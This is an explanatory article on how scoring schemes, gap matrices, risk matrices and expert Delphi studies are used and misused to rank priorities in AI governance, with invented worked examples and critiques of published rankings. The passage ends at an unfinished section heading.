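# Scoring and ranking schemes for setting priorities in AI governance

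## What a scoring scheme does and when one is used

A scoring scheme is a procedure for choosing among options that have no common measure. Its users list the options, rate each one on several criteria, and rank them by their combined ratings. In AI governance, foundations use such schemes to choose grants, research institutes to choose topics, and government units to decide which problems get staff. An option can be a risk, a company, a country, a policy or an area of research.

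Luke Muehlhauser's *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* defines AI governance broadly, as the norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions, governmental or not, that will influence how the development and deployment of AI affect society. He wrote it while running AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving.

There are many possible priorities in AI governance. US federal and state legislatures have introduced hundreds of AI bills in the last few years, and Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, find that legislators have no standard method for comparing them. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, collected remedies from members of the public for a single harm, political manipulation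 through generative AI. After merging near-duplicates, they had 31 remedies, which can be combined into just over two billion (2³¹) possible packages. Staff time is limited as well as money, and Open Philanthropy warned applicants that it might stop taking expressions of interest if it didn't have enough staff to evaluate them.

### Why the options are hard to compare

A grant in this field affects the world through a long chain of events. Muehlhauser gives a successful example from nuclear security. In 1991, as the Soviet Union broke up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on proliferation. Ash Carter and others wrote its report on the Soviet arsenal, and Carnegie's president arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Carter then helped draft the bill that the senators introduced, which became the Nunn–Lugar Act. By 2013, the resulting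 programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

Anyone scoring that grant in advance would have had to guess the probability of every link in the chain. If there were five links, each with a 50% chance of holding, the whole chain would hold about 3% of the time. At 70% per link, it would hold about 17% of the time, so a difference of opinion that looks modest at each link changes the total more than fivefold. The story also doesn't provide a success rate, because nobody keeps a record of the task forces whose reports had no effect.

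There are few repeated cases in AI governance to inform such guesses. A charity that hands out bed nets can compare villages with and without them, but a parliament passes its first law on frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) only once, with no otherwise identical country to show what would have happened without the law.

Results also come late. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) judged that, after ten years of Open Philanthropy, its early grants were only now old enough to show material signs of impact. Governments face a similar problem, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Most of the scores in an AI governance ranking are therefore forecasts, even if they are not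 labelled that way.

The most basic difficulty is that informed people disagree about whether an option would help at all. Muehlhauser wrote that it is "difficult to know which 'intermediate goals' we could pursue" that would clearly raise the odds of a good outcome from transformative AI. He uses "transformative AI" to mean software with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* defines an intermediate goal as one that is more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" and less specific than a particular intervention. One of Muehlhauser's examples is tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, which might reduce catastrophic risk or might increase it by favouring development in states with lower safety standards.

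He calls this "sign uncertainty", and it matters to funders because it can greatly reduce a grant's expected value. In his example, a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of almost no effect and a 40% chance of 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, at $25,000 a unit. If half of that 60% were instead a chance of 100 units of harm, the expected value would fall to 40 − 30 = 10 units and the cost per unit would rise to $100,000. A scale from 0 to 10 cannot represent harm unless its designers add negative numbers.

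The uncertainty remains. In 2023 Muehlhauser wrote that much had changed and listed 12 US policy goals that he tentatively favoured, but he warned that none had received sufficient scrutiny. He had moved within a year from weakly favouring semiconductor subsidies and public funding of AI research to weakly expecting them to do net harm, partly because such spending might bring dangerous systems sooner. More recently Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, could not determine whether export controls on chips would do more good than harm, because a larger American lead might leave more time for safety work but also make an agreement with China less likely.

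People score the same policy differently partly because they disagree about facts. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* calls these disputed facts "strategic parameters". They cover how AI will develop and how fast, who will build and deploy it, and which interventions governments can carry out. Someone who expects transformative AI in three years and someone who expects it in thirty will score a slow treaty negotiation differently, and both may be reasoning well. People also disagree about values. Two analysts could agree on every effect of an audit law and still rank it differently, because one cares most about catastrophe and the other about market concentration. Carvão and colleagues hold that every framework for policy analysis involves such value choices, and that its designer has a duty to make them visible and open to challenge.

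### The working parts

Every scheme begins with a list of options and can rank only what is on it. The options need roughly the same level of detail, or raters will be comparing a general aim with a draft statute. Barnett and colleagues wrote every option as an actor paired with an action, such as schools strengthening digital literacy or news publishers being transparent about their use of AI.

The next step is to choose the criteria on which people will rate the options. The British government's guidance of May 2024, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, requires criteria that capture the differences stakeholders care about and that do not causally affect one another. If an expert asked for a score on one criterion replies that "it depends on" the score on another, the criteria overlap. Such overlap is hard to avoid in AI governance. For example,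 weakening a treaty changes both how much good it would do and how easily governments would sign it, even though these look like separate criteria.

A score is the number or grade that an option receives on one criterion. British analysts give the best option on a criterion 100 and the worst 0, and ask experts to place the others in between. Barnett and colleagues took their scores from several sources. Members of the public rated each action for priority and agreement. The research team rated cost as low, moderate, high or nonviable, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.481 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, on which 1 is perfect). They used a language model, aligned to public ratings, to estimate how far a package of actions would reduce the severity and reach of the harm in a written scenario. They note that their harm figures therefore measure perceived mitigation.

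Weights set how much each criterion counts. In "swing weighting", participants base them on how much the gap between the worst and best options on each criterion matters to them. The criterion whose gap matters most gets 100, and one whose gap matters half as much gets 50. The British guidance rules out simply asking which criterion matters most. In its example, a person buying a family car cares greatly about safety, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, safety should hardly affect the choice.

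The aggregation rule turns the scores into one result. The usual rule is the weighted sum:

V = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where s₁ is the option's score on the first criterion, w₁ is the weight of that criterion, and so on. In a worked example from the guidance, an option with scores of 100, 75, 75 and 100 and weights of 25%, 50%, 10% and 15% gets 25 + 37.5 + 7.5 + 15 = 85. Barnett and colleagues use a close relative, F = αM − βC + γD. M stands for harm mitigation, C for cost and D for public support, and α, β and γ are weights that the user can change. Both rules allow compensation: a high score on one criterion makes up for a low score on another.

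Cost can also be left out of the scoring and weighting and compared with the total benefit at the end, as in the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*. The user can then see what each option delivers for its price. If cost is included in the sum, someone must decide how many points of harm reduction one point of cost is worth.

The last part is the ranking and a sensitivity analysis, in which analysts recompute the ranking with other scores or weights to see whether the top option changes. Some schemes stop earlier. ACT Treasury's *Multi-Criteria Analysis approach*, written for officials in the Australian Capital Territory, recommends against numerical weights and has project teams state the relative importance of criteria in words. Carvão and colleagues describe how strongly a bill bears on five aims, such as national security or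 civil and human rights, and leave the overall judgment to the reader.

British officials may use multi-criteria analysis only to shorten a long list of options. They first grade the options red, amber or green against the conditions for success and drop the reds. If one combination is green throughout, they need no scoring. If trade-offs remain, they may score and rank the options, but the shortlist then goes to cost–benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis. The Green Book, the Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, rejects "simple scoring and weighting" for its "lack of transparency and objectivity". Many AI governance rankings use this simple method. Cost–benefit and cost-effectiveness analysis are also hard to carry out in this field, for the reasons above, so a score that was adequate for shortlisting can end up determining the final choice.

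### What the numbers mean

Whether scores can be added depends on the type of scale. An ordinal scale shows only order. A scheme may label low, moderate and high cost as 1, 2 and 3, but the step from low to moderate may not be equal to the step from moderate to high. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps mean equal differences, but the zero is arbitrary, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as dollars, deaths or working hours, also has a true zero, and it is the only one of the three on which "twice as much" makes sense.

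Averaging requires at least an interval scale. Suppose two raters give one option a 1 and a 3, and both give another option a 2, so each option averages 2. Because the numbers show only the order of the grades, the designer could have labelled the top grade 5 instead of 3. The first option would then win by 3 to 2, even though the raters' judgments were the same.

Published surveys often add up ordinal answers, and often without harm. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) is a Delphi study, an expert survey in several anonymous rounds in which participants see one another's answers and may revise their own. The experts rated priorities for European AI governance from 1 to 5, giving total scores of 59 for the Data Governance Act, an EU law on data sharing, and 73 for the deployment and use of AI. The percentages behind the totals fit a panel of 19. At every possible cutoff between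 low and high grades, a larger share of the panel put deployment above the cutoff, so deployment would score higher under any numbering that kept the grades in order. GovAI's *New Survey* likewise reports an average agreement of 1.39, on a scale from −2 to 2, across 50 safety practices for AI companies. A majority agreed with 98% of the practices, so the broad finding does not depend on how the answers are spaced on the scale. A ranking of the 50 practices by average score would be more sensitive to that spacing wherever two averages were close.

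Multiplying scores requires stronger assumptions about the scales, because the size of the gap between two results depends on where the designers start each scale. Barnett and colleagues multiply public priority (1 to 3) by public agreement (1 to 7). Transparency by news publishers gets 2.82 × 7 = 19.74, and legal action against outlets that spread fake news gets 2.4 × 5.8 = 13.92, a lead of 42%. Had the priority scale run from 0 to 2, the same answers would have produced the same order but a lead of 57%.

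Scores on two different scales cannot simply be added, even if both are good interval scales, because a point on one may not be worth a point on the other. The weights specify how much a point on each scale is worth relative to a point on the other.

### Two lines of descent

Scoring schemes in AI governance come from two traditions. The older is multi-criteria decision analysis, a branch of operations research, which is the mathematical study of decisions in organisations. Public bodies have used it for decades, especially on environmental questions. The British manual *Multi-criteria analysis* covers several of its methods, including the weighted sum, multi-attribute utility theory, the analytic hierarchy process and outranking methods. The other tradition is effective altruism, a movement of donors and researchers who try to find where an extra unit of money or work does the most good.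 To compare causes as different as malaria, factory farming and AI, they settled on importance (how much good solving a problem would do), tractability (how far extra effort would solve it) and neglectedness (how little effort it now receives). Open Philanthropy belongs to this tradition, and Berger names "cause selection" among the subjects it spent its first decade learning. Neglect is still part of the funder's case for working on AI. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* points to firms' comparatively weak commercial incentives to invest in safety. The traditions differ in that multi-criteria analysts ask which of the available options the decision-makers prefer, while effective altruists ask what the next dollar would achieve.

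### An invented example

A simple example with three options and two criteria shows how scoring works. The options resemble real proposals. Muehlhauser included independent audits and incident reporting among his 12 goals in 2023, but left out new multilateral agreements because he had seen none that he expected to be both feasible and effective. The scores, from 0 to 10, are invented and are not a judgement of the actual policies.

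| Option (invented scores) | Importance | Tractability | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. International agreement on frontier AI | 9 | 3 | 6.0 |
| B. Mandatory third-party audits | 6 | 6.5 | 6.25 |
| C. Incident-reporting scheme | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |

With equal weights, A gets (9 + 3) / 2 = 6.0, B gets (6 + 6.5) / 2 = 6.25 and C gets (2 + 9) / 2 = 5.5. The audits come first, the agreement second and the reporting scheme third. The calculation treats both columns as interval scales and assumes that a point of importance is worth a point of tractability. The order by importance is A, B, C and the order by tractability is the reverse, so no option beats another on both criteria. B's first place therefore depends on the equal weights and on the decision to take an average.

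## Drawing up the list: maps of risks, actors and policies

A ranking orders only the options on its list, so leaving one out can change which comes first. In the invented example above, the international agreement would have come first if nobody had thought of audits, and the scores would not have revealed the gap. People drawing up such lists in AI governance can start from a map, meaning an inventory of risks, of actors and their activities, or of existing policies. Anything missing from the map will also be missing from the ranking unless someone notices and adds it.

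### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository offers a ready-made list of risks. It is a public database maintained by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland. The team collected published classifications of AI risk, copied out the categories and subcategories, and sorted these entries under its own headings. The first release, in 2024, held 777 entries from 43 documents. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,725 entries from 74 documents.

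In April 2024 the team searched an index of academic journals and seven preprint servers. Together with citations and experts' suggestions, the search produced 17,288 records. Software learned from the reviewers' decisions which records were likely to be relevant and moved those up the queue. The reviewers stopped after reading 7,945 titles and abstracts, because the last 50 were all irrelevant, and left the other 9,343 unread. This method can miss relevant papers. The team already considered four papers essential, and the first version of the software placed one of them several thousand places down the queue. The reviewers found it only after switching to another model.

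The database search found only 21 of the original 43 documents. Another 13 came from following citations and 9 from experts, and all 31 later additions came from recommendations. The systematic search therefore accounts for 28% of the documents, and the selection of the rest depended partly on what the team's contacts happened to know. The team also excluded documents that were not in English or that dealt with a single sector or a single category of risk, so a risk that only specialists write about may enter the repository late or not at all.

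The team took its first headings from the six areas of a taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. When entries did not fit, the team changed a heading or added one. These entries most often concerned the safety and failures of AI systems, security vulnerabilities, and competition between developers or other failures of governance. The resulting taxonomy has seven domains, such as "Misinformation", and 24 subdomains. The number of subdomains is a choice and has changed, since the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) still listed 23.

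One reviewer assigned each entry to a domain and discussed it with the team where necessary. The domains overlap, but each entry goes only in the "single most relevant category". AI-generated disinformation, for example, could go under "Misinformation" or "Malicious actors and misuse". This rule can change how the domains rank by number of entries. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper with figures updated to March 2025, puts 4% of entries under misinformation, the smallest share of any domain, and 16% under malicious use. The 16% includes 6% for "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale". Moving that whole subdomain to misinformation would give both domains 10% and make human-computer interaction, at 7%, the smallest. The team has not tested whether independent coders would sort the entries in the same way.

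The 1,725 entries also overlap, because the same risk recurs in many documents and a broad category such as "privacy risks" can be listed alongside its own subcategories. Weidinger's 2021 and 2022 taxonomies, for example, cover the same 13 subdomains and are both counted. The total itself is imprecise. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) announced about 200 new categories, but the totals in the two papers differ by 113.

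Anyone who uses the repository to measure attention must therefore choose between counting entries and counting documents. Multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, make up 3% of the entries in the earlier version and appear in 5% of the documents (about three). Competitive dynamics, meaning races between developers or states, make up 1% of the entries but appear in 21% of the documents. Multi-agent risks thus get three times as much attention as competitive dynamics by entries, but about a quarter as much by documents. Neither count measures how likely or severe a risk is. Slattery and colleagues did not record this information, but experts have rated the 24 subdomains on both in a separate exercise.

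### Maps of actors and activities

A funder choosing whom to support needs a list of what people in the field do. *A Map to Navigate AI Governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, arranges 17 activities in three pathways. The longest pathway runs through government. Researchers set broad priorities and study specific problems, think tanks turn the findings into recommendations, and lobbyists take these to lawmakers. After a law passes, regulators and standards bodies spell out its requirements, company compliance staff translate them into internal rules, and auditors or inspectors check the results. In another pathway, companies agree on industry norms, and in the third, a coalition of employees or investors presses a single company to change.

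The activities in these pathways are hard to rank because most of them are successive stages of one process rather than alternatives. Enforcement requires a law, which may achieve little unless it is enforced. A score for enforcement therefore depends on how well the earlier stages are going, and a funder would learn more by asking which stage is currently holding up the others.

The post also leaves out five areas that its authors found too specialised or knew too little about: military and national security, supply chains and trade, non-binding international instruments, activity outside the law, and academic governance. Export controls on chips belong to supply chains and trade, so a list of options taken from the 17 activities would omit one of the most disputed policies in the field. In the discussion below the post, they explain that they also considered grant-making and building up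 the effective altruism community, but left them out because these stretched the usual definition of AI governance, although both are real options for some funders.

The entries can also be countries. *AI Regulation Map* (riadeane, 2026) scores 196 countries on five dimensions and combines the scores into a single composite index. An automated research process updates the map every month. The software engineer who created it has no policy experience and asked readers for criticism, especially of the scoring method. Adding the index turned the map from an inventory into a ranking, so the choice of dimensions now affects each country's place.

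Stakeholder analysis, a technique from management, offers a simpler way to sort actors. Its power-interest grid asks how much power each actor has over an outcome and how much interest the actor takes in it. The answers put the actor in one of four boxes, and each box comes with standard advice. Suppose a small institute wants a national law requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. Its grid might contain these entries:

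| Actor (invented placements) | Power | Interest | Usual advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair of the committee drafting the bill | High | High | Work with closely |
| Large AI companies | High | High | Work with closely |
| Finance ministry | High | Low | Keep satisfied |
| Consumer groups | Low | High | Keep informed |
| Small firms that use AI tools | Low | Low | Monitor |

The grid puts the chair and the companies in the same box even if the chair wants the law and the companies want to stop it. It doesn't show which side an actor is on or whether anyone could change the actor's mind. An institute with time for ten meetings might do best to meet undecided committee members, so it would need to add both facts to the grid.

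The placements also apply to only one goal. If the institute switched to export controls, the trade ministry, which is not on this list, would move to the top. Because the grid sorts people by their influence on the outcome, those whom an AI failure would hurt most can end up in the "keep informed" box. An institute that gives weight to their interests would need to add a criterion for how much each group stands to lose.

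### A gap matrix taken apart

A gap matrix is a table with policies along one side and risks along the other. Each cell holds a score for how far a policy covers a risk, and low scores are supposed to show where work is missing. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) compares 21 governance instruments with 29 subcategories of risk, grouped in eight domains, in a matrix of 609 cells. The instruments include the EU AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration (a joint statement by governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit), and the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Franklin selected them for prominence, geographic diversity and relevance to frontier AI.

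A cell gets 0 if the instrument does not mention the risk, 1 if it mentions the risk without operative provisions, 2 if it sets specific requirements or recommends practices, and 3 if audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body back the provisions. Franklin scored the cells and published the excerpts and reasoning behind the scores, so readers can challenge any of them. The post reports no second scorer, so it gives no measure of how often another reader would have agreed.

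The average score across all cells is 0.64 out of 3. Domain averages range from 1.04 for Alignment and Control to 0.30 for Economic and Systemic risks, with Governance and Institutional risks at 0.85 and Human and Societal risks at 0.35. When Franklin combines the subcategories into the eight domains, 58% of the cells score 0 and only 2% score 3. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy averages 2.3 on Alignment and Control, compared with 1.3 for the EU AI Act, but only 0.3 on Economic and Systemic risks. Franklin concludes that company policies cover technical risks well but neglect the risks that the companies themselves contribute to, and so create a false impression of coverage.

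The average of 2.3 for Anthropic's policy conflicts with Franklin's statement in the post that no voluntary or corporate instrument scored 3 on any subcategory, because scores of 0, 1 and 2 cannot average more than 2. Either the policy received at least one 3, which the scale reserves for provisions with enforcement, or the average is wrong. The error matters because the comparison with the EU AI Act supports the post's main argument about companies.

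The comparison would be fragile even with correct figures, because the scale is ordinal and the averages depend on how the designer numbers the grades. An invented law with scores of 3, 1, 1 and 0 on four subcategories averages 1.25, while an invented company policy with 2 on each averages 2. If the designer thought enforcement was worth much more and labelled the top grade 10 instead of 3, the law would average 3 and overtake the policy.

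The sample also affects the averages. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies both score 2.3 on Alignment and Control. Without them, the domain's average falls from 1.04 to about 0.91, and its lead over Governance and Institutional risks shrinks from 0.19 to 0.09. Employment law, unemployment insurance and competition law already deal with job losses and market concentration, but they are not AI governance instruments. The score of 0.30 for economic risks therefore reflects how little AI instruments offer on these risks, even though governments have other means of dealing with them.

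A high score does not prove that an instrument works, either. Franklin notes that a 3 reflects intent, not effectiveness, and that the scale cannot distinguish a well-drafted provision from a poor one. A company can publish a detailed policy and then fail to follow it, and a regulator with strong powers may lack the staff to use them. Conversely, a law requiring laboratories to screen orders for synthetic DNA would score 0 if it did not mention AI, even though it could make an AI-assisted biological attack harder. Finding out what an instrument achieves would require looking at compliance and at what companies would have done without it.

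Franklin nevertheless infers that new governance work has the highest marginal return in the least-covered domains. Low coverage is at best evidence that a risk is neglected, and the return also depends on how much harm the risk would do and how much of that harm a new policy could prevent. Suppose economic disruption would reduce welfare by 100 units and a new law could prevent 1% of the loss, while loss of control over AI would reduce welfare by 1,000 units and better enforcement of existing rules could prevent 0.5%. The law would save 1 unit and the enforcement 5, even though loss of control already has more coverage. If the law could prevent 10% of the economic loss, it would save 10 units and rank first. The coverage scores are the same in both cases, so they cannot show which policy would prevent more harm.

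The post's explanation of the gaps weakens the inference. Franklin thinks coverage follows the tools institutions already have. Companies already run safety tests, for instance, while a response to job losses would need labour ministries, schools and welfare systems to act together. If that is right, the least-covered risks are also among the hardest to govern, so the same effort would achieve less on them. Franklin also describes enforcement as the binding constraint. That would favour adding enforcement to existing provisions, many of them in the better-covered domains, over writing the first provisions for neglected domains.

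*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a much larger gap map from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the MIT team, has some of the same limits. It classifies more than 950 documents by risk, sector and actor. The researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then used the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify the rest. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the documents are mostly proposals from American government bodies, and the majority are federal. A larger sample reduces the influence of any one document, but it cannot correct for the absence of other countries or for an error that the model repeats. For example, the model misunderstood the subdomain "governance failure", so the MIT AI Risk Initiative tells readers to disregard its apparently high coverage. Six test documents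 are a small sample for catching such mistakes across 24 subdomains.

### Splitting and merging options

Even a complete list can be divided in different ways. In the following invented example, 100 experts each name the risk they consider most urgent, and a funder looks up how much funding each risk currently receives. The first list has three entries. The second splits "malicious use" into three narrower risks, and each expert who chose "malicious use" from the first list picks one of those three instead.

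| Entry (invented figures) | Votes, first list | Votes, second list | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 42 | – | $90 million |
| Cyberattacks | – | 16 | $30 million |
| Weapons development | – | 15 | $30 million |
| Fraud | – | 11 | $30 million |
| Loss of control | 35 | 35 | $40 million |
| Job losses | 23 | 23 | $60 million |

On the first list, malicious use wins with 42 votes. The second list splits malicious use into three entries, and loss of control wins with 35 votes, while the highest-ranked of the three comes third with 16. The result changes even though no voter has changed their mind. Conversely, a list-maker who began with the second list's five entries could put malicious use first by merging those three.

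Splitting an entry can also make it look more neglected. Malicious use is the best-funded entry on the first list, with $90 million. After the split, each of its three parts has $30 million and looks more neglected than loss of control, which has $40 million. This would do no harm if the funder divided the importance of malicious use in the same way as the money. With a measure such as expected deaths, the parts add up to the whole, so the average funding per expected death stays the same. But a rater who gives malicious use an 8 on a scale from 0 to 10 is unlikely to give its parts scores that add up to 8. If each part gets a 7, it has a third of the original funding but seven-eighths of the original importance score.

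Averages in a gap matrix also depend on how finely each domain is divided. A domain with two subcategories that score 2 and 0 averages 1. Splitting the uncovered subcategory into three changes the scores to 2, 0, 0 and 0 and lowers the average to 0.5, even though the law is the same. Franklin lists eleven subcategories with almost no coverage. If all eleven are counted as zero, merging them into four broader subcategories that also score zero would raise the overall average from 0.64 to about 0.84.

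Such choices are built into published taxonomies. The MIT repository divides socioeconomic and environmental harm into six subdomains and misinformation into two. A funder who split a budget equally among all subdomains would spend 25% on the first domain and about 8% on the second, while splitting it equally among domains would give each about 14%. The repository also puts cyberattacks, weapons development and mass harm in one subdomain, so an expert who considers engineered pandemics catastrophic and malware manageable has to give both a single score.

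The right level of detail depends on the list's purpose, and the decision at hand often suggests it. Cyberattacks and weapons should be separate entries if a funder would hire different people and make separate grants for them, and a single entry if one grant would serve both. A designer who is unsure can run the ranking twice, once with the doubtful entries merged and once with them split. If the top option changes, the result depends on how the designer divided the list, and the funder should know that before allocating money.

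## Ranking AI risks by likelihood and harm

The usual way to rank a list of risks is to ask how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. Many organisations combine the two answers in a risk matrix, a table with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of harm along the other. The bands can be words, such as "remote" and "severe", or numbers. In one example from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, the likelihood band runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year on one site, and the harm band from one to ten deaths, with injuries counted as fractions of a death. Each cell has a score or a label, such as "high" or "low", that applies to every risk in it.

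### Faults of the risk matrix

One fault of risk matrices is that two risks that differ a hundredfold in expected deaths can get the same label. In the cell where the Ministry's numerical bands meet, the expected toll ranges from 1 × 1/100,000 = 0.00001 deaths a year to 10 × 1/10,000 = 0.001. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases fewer than 10%.

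A matrix can also reverse the true order of two risks. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated under an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably fall in the top frequency band. But an ounce counts as negligible harm and ten pounds as marginal or even critical, so the first leak is rated "medium" and the second "high". Over a week, the first leak releases 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second.

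Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why better bands would not remove the problem. If harm and probability are plotted on axes from 0 to 1 and risk is their product, points of equal risk lie on a curve that slopes downwards, because a rarer event must do more harm to be an equal risk. The cells have horizontal and vertical edges, so the curve passes through several of them and equal risks can get different labels.

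Cox worked out which matrices meet a few modest conditions, including that every risk in the top category must be larger than every risk in the bottom one. Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix with three colours meets them. The column of least harm and the row of least probability are green, the opposite corner is red, and the remaining cells are yellow. Even this matrix ranks some pairs of risks in the wrong order. A risk with a probability of 0.95 and a harm of 0.3 is labelled green, although the product is 0.285, while a risk with a probability and harm of 0.4 each is labelled yellow, with a product of only 0.16.

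Risk matrices make the most errors when frequent risks do little harm and rare ones do a lot. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes Cox's simplest case, in which frequency equals a constant minus severity. If the constant is 0.75 and each axis is split into "low" and "high" at 0.5, a risk with a severity of 0.7 has a frequency of 0.05. The matrix rates it medium because one rating is high and the other low, but the product of its frequency and severity is only 0.035. A risk with 0.375 on both axes is rated low, although its product is 0.14. Every medium risk in this example is smaller than every low one, so ordering such pairs at random would be more accurate than using the matrix.

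Risk matrices may produce fewer errors in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues built a matrix for 12 infection hazards in Canadian blood donations, where frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81. The "low" category held risks that differed a thousandfold, but no low risk was larger than a medium one. A reversal appeared only after they added invented cases from a curve fitted to the data. They support using the matrix as one input to a decision if its users understand the fault. AI risks plausibly show the same negative correlation, since biased hiring software is more common than an AI-assisted pandemic and does less harm. But Vatanpour and colleagues could check their matrix against records of how common each infection was, and nobody has such records for an AI-assisted pandemic.

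Numbering the bands and multiplying the numbers does not help, because the order then depends on the numbering, as it does with averages of ordinal grades. Krisper lists 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 among the options for a five-band scale. With the first numbering, a risk of very low probability and very high harm scores 1 × 5 = 5, and a risk of low probability and medium harm scores 2 × 3 = 6, so the second risk ranks higher. With the other numbering, the scores are 1 × 16 = 16 and 2 × 4 = 8, so the first risk ranks higher. Krisper would drop the bands and estimate actual quantities, with a range or a probability distribution for each.

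### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, went part of the way towards such distributions. They ran a Delphi study in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository. Each expert had at least two years' relevant work experience or three substantive research contributions. In the first round, in September 2025, the experts gave ratings and, if they wished, reasons. In October and again in November, they saw charts of the panel's answers and anonymous comments, and could revise their ratings. Of the experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. They gave detailed ratings only for risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

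For each risk, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm that might occur by 2030. An expert who expected modest harm but feared a disaster could express both views, which is not possible when choosing a single cell of a matrix. The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address them.

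The levels had anchors in ten areas of harm, three of which appear here:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
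| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told the experts to use the highest level that applied if a risk could cause several types of harm.

The team ranked the risks by mean severity, the average of the levels weighted by the points. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives an example with 20% on level 1, 30% on level 2, 30% on level 3, 15% on level 4 and 5% on level 5. Multiplying each level by its share and adding the results (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25) gives a mean of 2.55. Under business as usual, these five risks had the highest means:

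| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Probability of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

Only 0.05 of a point separates the first risk from the fifth, and the intervals overlap heavily. The interval for competitive dynamics includes the central estimates for dangerous capabilities, weapons and power centralisation. The team calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means resampling the panel at random many times and recomputing the average each time. The intervals therefore show how much the result might have changed with a different sample of similar experts. They do not account for the possibility that such experts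 are too worried or too relaxed as a group.

The panel put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. Combining these figures into an overall probability requires knowing how the risks are related. If 18 risks each had exactly a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If one event accounted for all the figures, the chance could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the panel for this overall probability, and they expect catastrophic outcomes to be correlated. Some of the risks also overlap by definition. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers deliberate use of AI to do harm, while "dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. An AI system that helped someone make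 a biological weapon could fit either category.

In the scenario with pragmatic mitigations, mean severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points for every risk, and the ranking by likelihood of catastrophe changed. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12%, followed by inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation, at 11%. Competitive dynamics fell from about 17% to 7%. All 24 risks stayed at 5% or above. The figure for environmental harm is based on ratings from 34 people who had named it as their field.

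### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

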